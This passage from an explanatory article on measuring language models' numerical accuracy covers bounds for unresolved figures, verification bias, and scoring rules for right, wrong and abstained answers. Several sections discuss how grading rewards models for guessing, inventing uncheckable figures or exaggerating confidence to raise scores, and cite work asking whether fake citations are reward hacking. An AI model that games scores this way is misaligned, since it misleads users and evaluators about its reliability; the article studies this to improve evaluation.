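| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
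| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages presumably count individual figures, since 34% of ten tables isn't a whole number. Surprisingly, loading the publication didn't help, but five prompts are too few to show that it made the answers worse. The low scores may partly reflect figures from earlier issues, which would be outdated rather than invented.

The IMF's own system, also called StatGPT, uses a language model only to turn a question into a database query, and the figure comes from the statistical agency's records. The query still has to select the right record from many candidates, because an exact figure from the wrong series is a wrong answer. For a request as simple as "growth and inflation" in the G7, the presentation *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists about twenty data providers and several measures,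 including gross domestic product, gross domestic income and various price indices.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers, mentioned earlier for its example of Philippine growth, checks whether the number on a user's screen matches a record. It works in four steps:

1. A program retrieves data records that are relevant to the question. Each has an identifier, a value and details of what the value measures.
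2. The model writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number that it takes from one.
3. A separate program compares each of these numbers with its record. Depending on the rules for that kind of figure, it may require an exact match or allow rounding, a different scale such as thousands, or a tolerance if the text says "about".
4. The screen shows a mark next to each number that passes and a warning next to each one that fails. A number without an identifier is "bare" and gets no mark.

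The separate program assigns the marks, so the model can't get one by writing "verified" in its answer. But the program checks the number only against the record's value, not against the surrounding sentence. If the model writes about growth in 2024 but attaches the record for 2023, a number that matches that record will pass. A user can catch the mistake by looking at the record's details, which are also shown on the screen. Solatorio also doesn't claim that the data are true, and a guess entered in the database can receive a mark.

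A number with no record in the database always appears unmarked. If the database has no attendance figures for a castle, "41,200" is unmarked whether it comes from the ticket books or the model invented it. Even 5.7%, the official figure for Philippine growth, is unmarked if the model omits the identifier. An evaluator using the scheme for grading should therefore treat unmarked numbers as unresolved and look up by hand any that the database could cover. A larger collection such as Data Commons, which combines public statistics from many sources, can reduce the count of unmarked numbers only for the subjects it includes.

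## What can be concluded when many answers stay unresolved

Even with databases and judge models, an evaluator may be unable to resolve many figures and still have to report the model's accuracy. In the invented example, 42 of the 140 committed figures are confirmed, 28 are contradicted and 70 are unresolved. Accuracy on the resolved figures is 60% (42 of 70), but those are only half of the committed figures.

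### The lowest and highest possible accuracy

Let N be the number of committed figures, C the number confirmed and U the number unresolved. Accuracy is lowest if every unresolved figure is wrong and highest if every one is right, so

C ÷ N ≤ accuracy ≤ (C + U) ÷ N

In the invented example, the limits are 42 ÷ 140 = 30% and 112 ÷ 140 = 80%. They differ by U ÷ N, or 50 percentage points, which is the share of figures the evaluator couldn't check. These limits hold whatever the unresolved figures turn out to be, provided the evaluator's other verdicts are correct.

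The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys in which some people don't answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, dates the formal analysis to his own work of 1989. Three statisticians, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, had suggested something similar in 1954, but Cochran later wrote that the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski's derivation splits the unknown share into an observed part and a missing part. For a model's figures, this gives

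accuracy = coverage × accuracy of checked figures + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of unresolved figures

The evaluator knows everything on the right-hand side except the last term, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Asking more questions doesn't narrow the limits. If the evaluator collected 1,400 committed figures and could again check only half of them, with the same results, the limits would still be 30% and 80%. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but the number of unresolved figures grows too.

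To report 60% for all 140 figures, the evaluator has to assume that the unresolved figures are as accurate as the checked ones. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible unless the researcher controlled what was missing through a randomised experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. An evaluator can show what each assumption contributes:

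| Assumption about the 70 unresolved figures | Accuracy of all 140 |
|---|---|
| None | 30% to 80% |
| No more accurate than the checked figures | 30% to 60% |
| No more accurate than the checked figures, and at least half as accurate | 45% to 60% |
| Exactly as accurate as the checked figures | 60% |

The limits also affect comparisons between models. Suppose a second model answers the same 140 questions, and the evaluator confirms 56 of its figures, contradicts 42 and leaves 42 unresolved. Its accuracy is between 40% and 70%. The first model leads by 60% to 57% among checked figures, but the two ranges overlap, so either model could be more accurate. The evaluator can narrow the comparison by setting aside questions on which both models gave the same unresolved figure, because both are right or both are wrong on those questions.

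### Rates that leave out unresolved claims

*LLMPEDIA*, described earlier, shows how much a rate can depend on leaving out unresolved claims. Saeed and Razniewski define "precision" as the number of supported claims divided by the number that were either supported or refuted. For GPT-5 mini's random sample, they report a precision of 97.1%, but also report that the evidence supported only 68.4% of all claims.

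The encyclopedia began with one article, on the engineer Vannevar Bush, and grew by repeatedly adding articles on the subjects that existing articles linked to. Saeed and Razniewski report the verdicts by the number of links from the Bush article. The last column of the table adds the refuted and unresolved shares to give the highest possible share of false claims.

| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient evidence | Precision | Possible share of false claims |
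|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 2% to 6% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% | 1% to 20% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% | 1% to 44% |

The paper concludes that the model "is not asserting more falsehoods at depth" and that the evidence doesn't cover what the model knows. The verdicts don't establish that, since the share of false claims six links out could be 1% or 44%. There is also reason to suspect that this share rises with depth. A checker can refute a claim only if a source contradicts it, and an article about a minor scientist seldom mentions that she didn't win a particular prize. Invented details will therefore tend to be marked "insufficient" rather than "refuted".

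The limits for the whole sample are wider still, because the 68.4% applies only to subjects that have a Wikipedia article, which made up 56.7% of the sample. If claims about the other subjects count as unresolved, Wikipedia supports about 39% of all claims, and the share that are true could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Saeed and Razniewski also checked subjects missing from Wikipedia against selected websites and found support for 57.6% of claims. That rate excludes the 28.2% of those subjects that had no usable web evidence.

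*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) gives a range for the rate of unsupported claims instead of a single figure. Two automatic checkers looked for support for 2,000 claims by Reddit Answers, the AI search tool of the discussion site Reddit. One checker found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both rejected 8.7%, at least one rejected 31.1%, and the paper states that the true rate "cannot be identified" from these results. Unlike Manski's limits, this range could exclude the true rate, because both checkers can make the same mistake. The paper presents its comparison between topics as more reliable, since both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance.

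### Why checked figures are a biased sample

Reference values are usually easier to find for well-documented facts than for obscure ones. A model is also more likely to remember well-documented facts, because they appeared more often in its training text. The checked figures will therefore tend to be more accurate than the unresolved ones, so the 60% is probably too high for the full set.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. To measure how well a test detects a disease, researchers compare its results with a more reliable examination, but often only some patients have that examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate biopsy, which doctors recommend only to men whose blood level of a certain protein exceeds a threshold.

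Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. A test is positive for 70 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors then examine everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result, examined | 70 | 90 |
| Negative result, examined | 3 | 81 |
| Negative result, not examined | 27 | 729 |

The test detects 70% of ill people, but a researcher who counts only the people examined will find that it detected 70 of 73, or 96%. The researcher will also underestimate how often the test clears healthy people, finding 81 of 171 (47%) instead of 810 of 900 (90%).

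Begg and Greenes proposed a correction. Of the 84 examined people with a negative result, 3 were ill. Applying that proportion to all 840 people with a negative result gives 30 ill people and the right detection rate, 70 out of 100. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the correction assumes doctors chose whom to examine based only on the test result. If they also sent patients who looked unwell, the estimate would be wrong, and researchers can't test the assumption with the data they have. The correction is also unreliable when it rests on very few cases. If the doctors had by chance found 1 ill person instead of 3, the estimated detection rate would have been 88%, and if they had found 6, it would have been 54%.

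An evaluator can apply the same idea to a model's figures by grouping them according to how well documented their subjects are. Suppose the 140 figures in the invented example divide as follows:

| Subject | Committed figures | Checked | Confirmed | Confirmed share of checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known places | 60 | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Obscure places | 80 | 20 | 6 | 30% |

If the unresolved figures in each group are as accurate as the checked ones, about 43 of the 60 figures on well-known places and 24 of the 80 on obscure places are right, for a total of 67 out of 140, or 48%. This is lower than the 60% accuracy of the checked figures because obscure places account for more than half of all the figures but only 20 of the 70 checked ones. The estimate may still be too high, since the 20 obscure places for which the evaluator found a reference value are probably better documented than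 the other 60.

The bias can also run in the other direction, so that the checked figures are less accurate than the rest. This can happen in several ways:

- The evaluator looks up suspicious figures first, just as doctors examine people with positive results. Wrong figures are then more likely to be checked than right ones.
- The evaluator relies on totals and population limits, which can contradict a figure but can't confirm one.
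- Well-documented statistics are revised often, while obscure ones appear once and never change. A model that learned the first edition of each will be out of date mainly on the figures that the evaluator can check.
- The model learned obscure figures from books or archives that the evaluator can't reach.

An evaluator should therefore record how they chose which figures to look up, so that readers can judge whether the 60% is likely to be too high or too low. Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

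### The DataGemma evaluation

Google's evaluation of DataGemma, from September 2024, involved low coverage and a faulty reference at once. The models are long out of date, but the published numbers are detailed enough to check. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained small models from Google's Gemma family to consult Data Commons, the collection of public statistics mentioned earlier. Their first method works in three steps:

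1. The model answers a user's query. Next to each statistic in its answer, it writes a question in plain English that asks for the same statistic.
2. A program turns that question into a database query.
3. If the database returns a value, the user sees it beside the model's own figure.

The method was tested on 101 queries, 96 of which concerned statistics. Results are reported by figure rather than by query because one answer can contain many figures. When the database returned a value, human evaluators judged both that value and the model's, consulting the websites of statistical agencies when necessary.

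| | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Figures with a database value | 366 | 114 |
| Database value right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database did far better than the models, but its answers were still wrong or irrelevant about 40% of the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues explain that it often returned a "somewhat related answer" because it had no data for the question asked. The smaller model gave about 18 right figures, and the database value was also right for only 8 of them. An evaluator who used the database value as the reference without checking it would have wrongly marked the other 10 as contradicted.

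The percentages also leave some figures unclassified. For the smaller model, at least one value was right for 60.4% of figures and both were wrong for 32.5%, which leaves 7.1%. In another table, 7.1% is also the share of figures for which the model wrote an irrelevant question. These may be the missing figures, but in the text they are counted among those for which both values were wrong.

Coverage is harder to establish. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the database returned a response to only about 23–24% of the generated questions. But their table of reasons for missing data lists 793 generated questions for the smaller model and 407 for the larger one. With 366 and 114 responses respectively, the rates would be 46% and 28%. The table leaves out queries that weren't about statistics, which the 23–24% figure includes, but these can hardly explain the gap because there were only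 five, such as one about a haiku.

The range of possible accuracy for the smaller model depends on the choice of denominator. If the database covered 46% of the model's figures, between 2% and 56% of all its figures were right. If it covered 23–24%, the upper limit rises to about 78%. The 4.9% describes only the figures the database could check. Data Commons has much more data on the United States than on other countries, so those were probably among the better-documented figures, and the true share of correct figures is likely near the low end. This is a judgment about the unresolved figures that the evaluation didn't test.

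In a second method, the system fetched tables from the database before a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that 98.6% of 210 statistical claims were accurate, compared with 39% of 28 claims when Gemini worked without the tables. But they judged the 210 claims against the fetched tables, so "accurate" means the model copied the table correctly. Only 24 of the 101 answers used the tables.

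### Researching a random sample

The evaluator can learn a lot about the 70 unresolved figures by picking 20 at random and researching each for as long as it takes, for example by writing to the castle's operator or visiting an archive. The choice has to be random because the 20 easiest figures to research would be the best-documented ones, and choosing them would reintroduce the bias.

The researcher should look for each reference value before seeing the model's figure. Someone who knows that the model answered 41,200 may stop searching at the first page that agrees. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) similarly advises that members of an expert panel deciding whether a patient is ill shouldn't know the result of the test under study.

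Suppose 6 of the 20 figures prove right and 14 wrong. We would then estimate that 30% of the 70 unresolved figures, or 21, are right. Adding the 42 confirmed figures gives 63 right out of 140, an estimated accuracy of 45%.

The 20 figures may not be typical of the 70, so the estimate needs a margin of error. If n is the number of figures researched and p the share of them that proved right, the margin for a 95% interval is approximately

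1.96 × (U ÷ N) × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1) × (1 − n ÷ U)]

The last factor shrinks the margin as the sample approaches the full set of unresolved figures. With U ÷ N = 0.5, p = 0.3 and n = 20, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 36% to 54% and excludes the 60% the evaluator would have reported from the checked figures alone. The table shows the margin for different sample sizes, assuming 30% of the researched figures are right in each case.

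| Unresolved figures researched | Estimated accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | ±14 points |
| 20 | 45% | ±9 points |
| 40 | 45% | ±5 points |
| 70 | 45% | none |

The margin covers only the uncertainty about these 140 figures. An evaluator who wants to predict the model's accuracy on new questions has to add the uncertainty from having asked only 200. The interval also gives a weaker guarantee than the limits derived earlier, because a random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. With 20 more figures settled, the limits that need no assumption are 34% and 70%.

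The same sample can also show how often a judge model errs on unresolved figures, a rate needed to correct for the judge's errors.

Suppose that, even after thorough research, 6 of the 20 figures prove right, 9 prove wrong, and 5 can't be settled because the records no longer exist. If the evaluator drops those 5, then 6 of 15 figures (40%) are right, and the estimated accuracy is 50%. But this again assumes that the 5 are as accurate as the others. Without that assumption, between 6 and 11 of the 20 figures are right, which puts the estimated accuracy between 45% and 57.5%. Adding the margin of error at each end gives a range of 36% to 67%, so the evaluator can no longer rule out 60%. If none of the 20 could be settled, the range would go back to 30% to 80%.

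Thorough research may also rely on a different kind of source from the first search. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result were to have an X-ray, while most of the others only got a phone call about a week later. The study combined the two kinds of follow-up as if they were equally reliable. When de Groot and colleagues estimated what X-rays alone would have shown, the test was no longer good enough at ruling out fractures. An evaluator who takes some reference values from official statistics and others from an operator's recollection should therefore report the two groups separately.

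### The counts to publish

Under medical guidelines, researchers should report missing and inconclusive results openly, but many don't. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that only about a third of the diagnostic studies in a set of reviews reported inconclusive results adequately. Evaluations of language models can mislead in the same way. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) warns that when researchers verify answers selectively, the accuracy of the accepted answers can't be treated as the accuracy of the whole sample. Readers need the separate counts, as they did in the memoir audit described earlier.

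An evaluator should also compare the checked and unresolved figures on whatever is known about both, such as country, year and topic, as de Groot and colleagues recommend for patients. The comparison could show readers, for example, that most of the unresolved figures concern small towns while most of the checked ones concern capitals. The report should state the sources searched, the time spent, the tolerance, the prompt, the date of the test, and the number of figures contradicted only by a total or a population limit.

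The table lists the minimum set of counts, with values from the invented example and the follow-up in which all 20 figures could be settled.

| Count | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Questions asked | 200 |
| Refusals, divided into lack of knowledge and policy | 40 |
| Non-committal answers | 20 |
| Committed figures | 140 |
| Confirmed in the first search | 42 |
| Contradicted in the first search | 28 |
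| Unresolved after the first search, divided by reason | 70 |
| Unresolved figures drawn at random for further research | 20 |
| Of these, confirmed | 6 |
| Of these, contradicted | 14 |
| Of these, still unresolved | 0 |

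## How points are assigned to right, wrong, refused and unresolved answers

Counts alone don't always show which of two models did better, since one may give more right answers and the other fewer wrong ones. To rank them, an evaluator has to assign points to each kind of answer. The choice of points also matters because developers train and select models to do well on published tests.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

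The simplest rule, plain accuracy, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average and refusing earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. The model in the invented example gave no figure for 60 of the 200 questions. If it had guessed on all 60 with a 10% chance of being right each time, we would expect 6 more right figures and 54 more wrong ones. Its expected score would rise by 6 points, because plain accuracy deducts nothing for wrong answers.

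*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where a random guess has a fair chance of being right. For numerical questions, that chance depends on the tolerance. A blind guess at a castle's attendance will seldom fall within 1% of the reference value but will fall within 15% more often, so a wider tolerance raises the expected score from guessing.

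Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why language models hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading helps to explain why models keep stating falsehoods. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Their example is birthdays, and a castle's attendance is similar. They define the singleton rate as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. In an idealised setting where the facts are independent of each other, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

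error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate for birthdays is at least about 18% minus δ. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but δ would then be large, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

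Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

The argument shows that guessing scores better on average than refusing under these rules, but not how many of a model's errors result from that incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating the two empirically. Epoch AI's prompt change, described earlier, is some evidence that incentives matter, since models almost stopped refusing when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. However, the change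 tested the effect of an instruction rather than the effect of training.

### The penalty rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs k points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × k on average. This is above zero only if

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

An evaluator who wants answers only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold t can set k ÷ (1 + k) equal to t and solve for k, which gives

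k = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2-point penalty for 75% in the 2025 paper is an error.) A model with a 60% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering at the 50% threshold, but loses an average of 0.6 at the 75% threshold.

Other versions of the rule assign different points but favour the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A 2026 version of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, published in Nature, has no negative points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes it as giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining.

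| Points at a threshold of 75% | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Scaled-down penalty | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Dividing the first row by four gives the second, and adding 0.75 to each entry of the second gives the third. A lead of 4 points per 100 questions on the first scale is therefore equivalent to a lead of 1 point on the other two, so a report should include the scale.

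For numerical answers, p is the chance that the answer is within the tolerance. Suppose a model's estimate of a castle's attendance has a 60% chance of being within 5% of the reference value and a 35% chance of being within 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the model should answer if the tolerance is 5% and abstain if it is 1%. An evaluator who tells the model the penalty should therefore also state the tolerance.

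### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, so that the test-taker knows when a guess is worthwhile. Some entrance exams already work this way, including India's JEE and NEET, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

Their main reason for stating the penalty is fairness. When the penalty is hidden, a test partly measures whether a model's habits happen to suit it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given no threshold and became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. If that confidence is accurate, this habit suits a penalty of about 0.63 points, and the model would answer too often under any larger one. When the rule is stated, one model can in principle do best at every threshold.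 An evaluator can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises.

Under the proposal, the organisers of established tests would also adopt the rule, because developers compete on those tests. Persuading them to do so is harder than publishing another specialised test.

Several objections are worth considering:

- **The thresholds are arbitrary.** The right penalty depends on the harm that an error would cause, which differs between a quiz and a hospital. Kalai and colleagues agree, but they consider penalties matched to real harms impractical and reply that even an arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the question states it.
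- **Better models will solve the problem anyway.** OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the paper, replies that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. Search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model that finds nothing can still gain by guessing.
- **Right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories.** A figure that is 6% off and one that is off by a factor of 100 receive the same penalty under a 5% tolerance. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" and defend it as an improvement on two categories. An evaluator of numerical answers can add the error measures described earlier.
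- **A model may not know its chance of being right.** *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes this point about its own scoring rule, which provides an incentive but no knowledge.

Moon tested a further objection, that models may not follow the stated rule at all. The main test used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from four families at three stages of training each. The prompt stated a threshold and the credit for abstaining. In some runs, it also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

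| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often when the threshold rose, but these models abstained slightly less. The extra line affected abstention far more than the threshold did, so a high refusal rate isn't evidence that a model bases its refusals on how likely it is to be right. Without the line, all 12 versions would have scored higher at the 75% threshold by abstaining on every question.

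In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. Their decisions still scored only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models also weighed their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't fully isolate the failure to apply the rule.

Larger models may respond better. According to Moon, the case study in the Nature paper found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. These failures mean that adding the rule to a prompt won't by itself make a model's figures more reliable, but they aren't a reason to reject the rule, since a test is useful partly because models can fail it.

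A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and released only the answers whose corrected probability exceeded the threshold. This left answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, the procedure scored higher than the extra line for all 12 versions. But when Moon derived the correction from one question set and applied it to another that covered both well-known and less popular subjects, the procedure scored worse at 75% than always abstaining. An evaluator with many unresolved figures faces the same difficulty, because the known answers mostly concern better-documented subjects.

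### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of one point in AA-Omniscience, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. As they describe it, their prompt encourages abstaining but doesn't state a threshold. Let c be the number of correct answers, m the number partially correct, i the number incorrect and a the number not attempted. The three main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + m + i + a)

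accuracy = c ÷ (c + m + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (m + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Partially correct answers also score 0. A model can therefore avoid the risk of a penalty by answering "25" when the value could be either 24.8 or 24.9.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that is rarely wrong can still have a high rate. A model that gets 98 of 100 questions right and the other 2 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 20 right and 30 wrong and declines 50 has a rate of 37.5%, although it gives 15 times as many wrong answers.

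Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026 and now calls the index the "Net Score". The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from version 1. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. Some of the figures below are from the page, and the approximate ones are calculated from the formulas.

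| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 failed to answer about 32% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to about 22%, so its hallucination rate is 22 ÷ 32, or 69%. This greatly overstates the chance that one of its figures is wrong, since only about a quarter of its answers that were either correct or incorrect were incorrect.

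The ranking of the two models depends on the penalty. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3 points, Claude would score about 2 and Gemini about 45. They would tie at a penalty of about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 35%. This calculation assumes their answers would stay the same, but a model told about a different penalty might answer different questions.

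Reporting accuracy and hallucination rate separately shows the trade-off, but adding them together can cancel the credit for extra correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its general index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered an additional 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise to 69%, which would add 0.10 points to the general index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 31, which would lower the index by 0.11 points. The published figures are too rounded for the 0.01-point difference to be meaningful, so the extra correct answers would effectively leave the index unchanged. The net score avoids this problem because it rises whenever a correct answer replaces an abstention.

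### Two models with unresolved figures

All these rules assume that the evaluator knows whether each answer is right. Suppose the evaluator compares the model in the invented example, now called model A, with a more cautious model B on the same 200 questions.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 42 | 38 |
| Contradicted | 28 | 12 |
| Unresolved | 70 | 20 |
| No figure given | 60 | 130 |

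The evaluator gives 1 point for each confirmed figure, subtracts 1 for each contradicted figure, and gives 0 when the model provides no figure. The total also depends on how many points the evaluator assigns to unresolved figures.

| Unresolved figures count as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 14 | 26 |
| Wrong | −56 | 6 |
| Right | 84 | 46 |

If q is the share of unresolved figures that are right, and is the same for both models, the scores are

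A = 14 + 70 × (2q − 1)

B = 26 + 20 × (2q − 1)

A leads only if 50 × (2q − 1) exceeds 12, so q must be above 62%. A larger penalty raises this threshold, because A already has more wrong figures and more unresolved ones that might be wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong figure | When A leads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always |
| 1 | If more than 62% of unresolved figures are right |
| 3 | If more than 97% are right |
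| 9 | Never |

The assumption that q is the same for both models is doubtful, because B gave far fewer figures and may have given only those it was more likely to get right. If 60% of A's unresolved figures and 80% of B's were right, A would score 28 and B 38.

The follow-up research described earlier can settle this comparison without assuming anything about B. It estimated that 30% of A's unresolved figures are right. A's score is then 14 + 70 × (−0.4) = −14, which is below the 6 points that B would score if all its unresolved figures were wrong. Sampling error weakens this result a little, because at the upper end of the 95% interval about 47% of A's unresolved figures are right and A scores about 10. In that case, B still leads if at least 3 of its 20 unresolved figures are right.

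### What each treatment rewards

An evaluator can drop unresolved answers, give them zero points, count them as wrong, or weight them by their estimated probability of being right. Each choice gives developers a different incentive to make their models answer or abstain on questions that are hard to check.

Dropping an unresolved answer removes its question from the calculation. A then has 14 points on 130 questions, an average of 0.11, and B has 26 on 180, an average of 0.14. A refusal still counts as a zero, so a model with a positive average can raise it by replacing refusals with invented figures that nobody can check. If B did this on 100 questions, it would have 26 points on 80 questions, and its average would rise to 0.33.

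If unresolved answers count as zero, they score the same as refusals. Fabricating a figure then neither gains nor loses points on questions that are certain to stay unresolved. For questions that the evaluator might be able to check, the threshold stays at t as long as right and wrong figures are equally likely to be settled. The threshold falls if the evaluator only searches for pages that support the model's figure, because such a search confirms right figures more often than it contradicts wrong ones. Suppose it settles 60% of right figures and 30% of wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 point, a figure with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06 points on average, which is more than a refusal earns. The actual threshold is about 33%, not the intended 50%.

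Counting unresolved figures as wrong removes any gain from making up uncheckable ones, but it also penalises correct answers about obscure subjects. If the evaluator can settle half of the figures, a model that is certain to be right earns a point half the time and loses a point the other half, so on average it gains nothing by answering. A developer would get the best score by having the model answer only well-documented questions, where people need its help least. This rule makes sense when the task requires a checkable source for every figure, as in an official report. The evaluator should state that requirement in the prompt and describe the result as a score for supported figures, not accuracy.

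Weighting by probability gives each unresolved figure q − (1 − q) × k points. With a penalty of 1 point and q = 30%, A scores −14 and B scores 18. What this rewards depends on where q comes from:

- If the evaluator assumes one value for all models, the model's own chance of being right has no effect on the score of an unresolved figure. At q = 60%, every such figure earns 0.2 points, even an invented one. At q = 30%, every one loses 0.4, even a correct one.
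- If q is the model's stated confidence, a developer can raise the score by training the model to exaggerate.
- If a judge model estimates q, plausible figures earn more than implausible ones, whether or not they are true.
- If the evaluator researches a random sample of each model's unresolved figures, a model that invents more of them gets a lower q and a lower score.

Researching unresolved figures at random is the best of these options, because it makes an unresolved figure's expected score depend again on whether the figure is right. An evaluator who can't research every model's figures can count unresolved ones as zero, keep refusals in the average, and also publish the scores each model would get if all its unresolved figures were wrong and if all were right. Those scores are −56 and 84 for A, and 6 and 46 for B. Figures that even thorough research can't settle also need a rule, which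 the evaluator should choose before seeing which model it favours.
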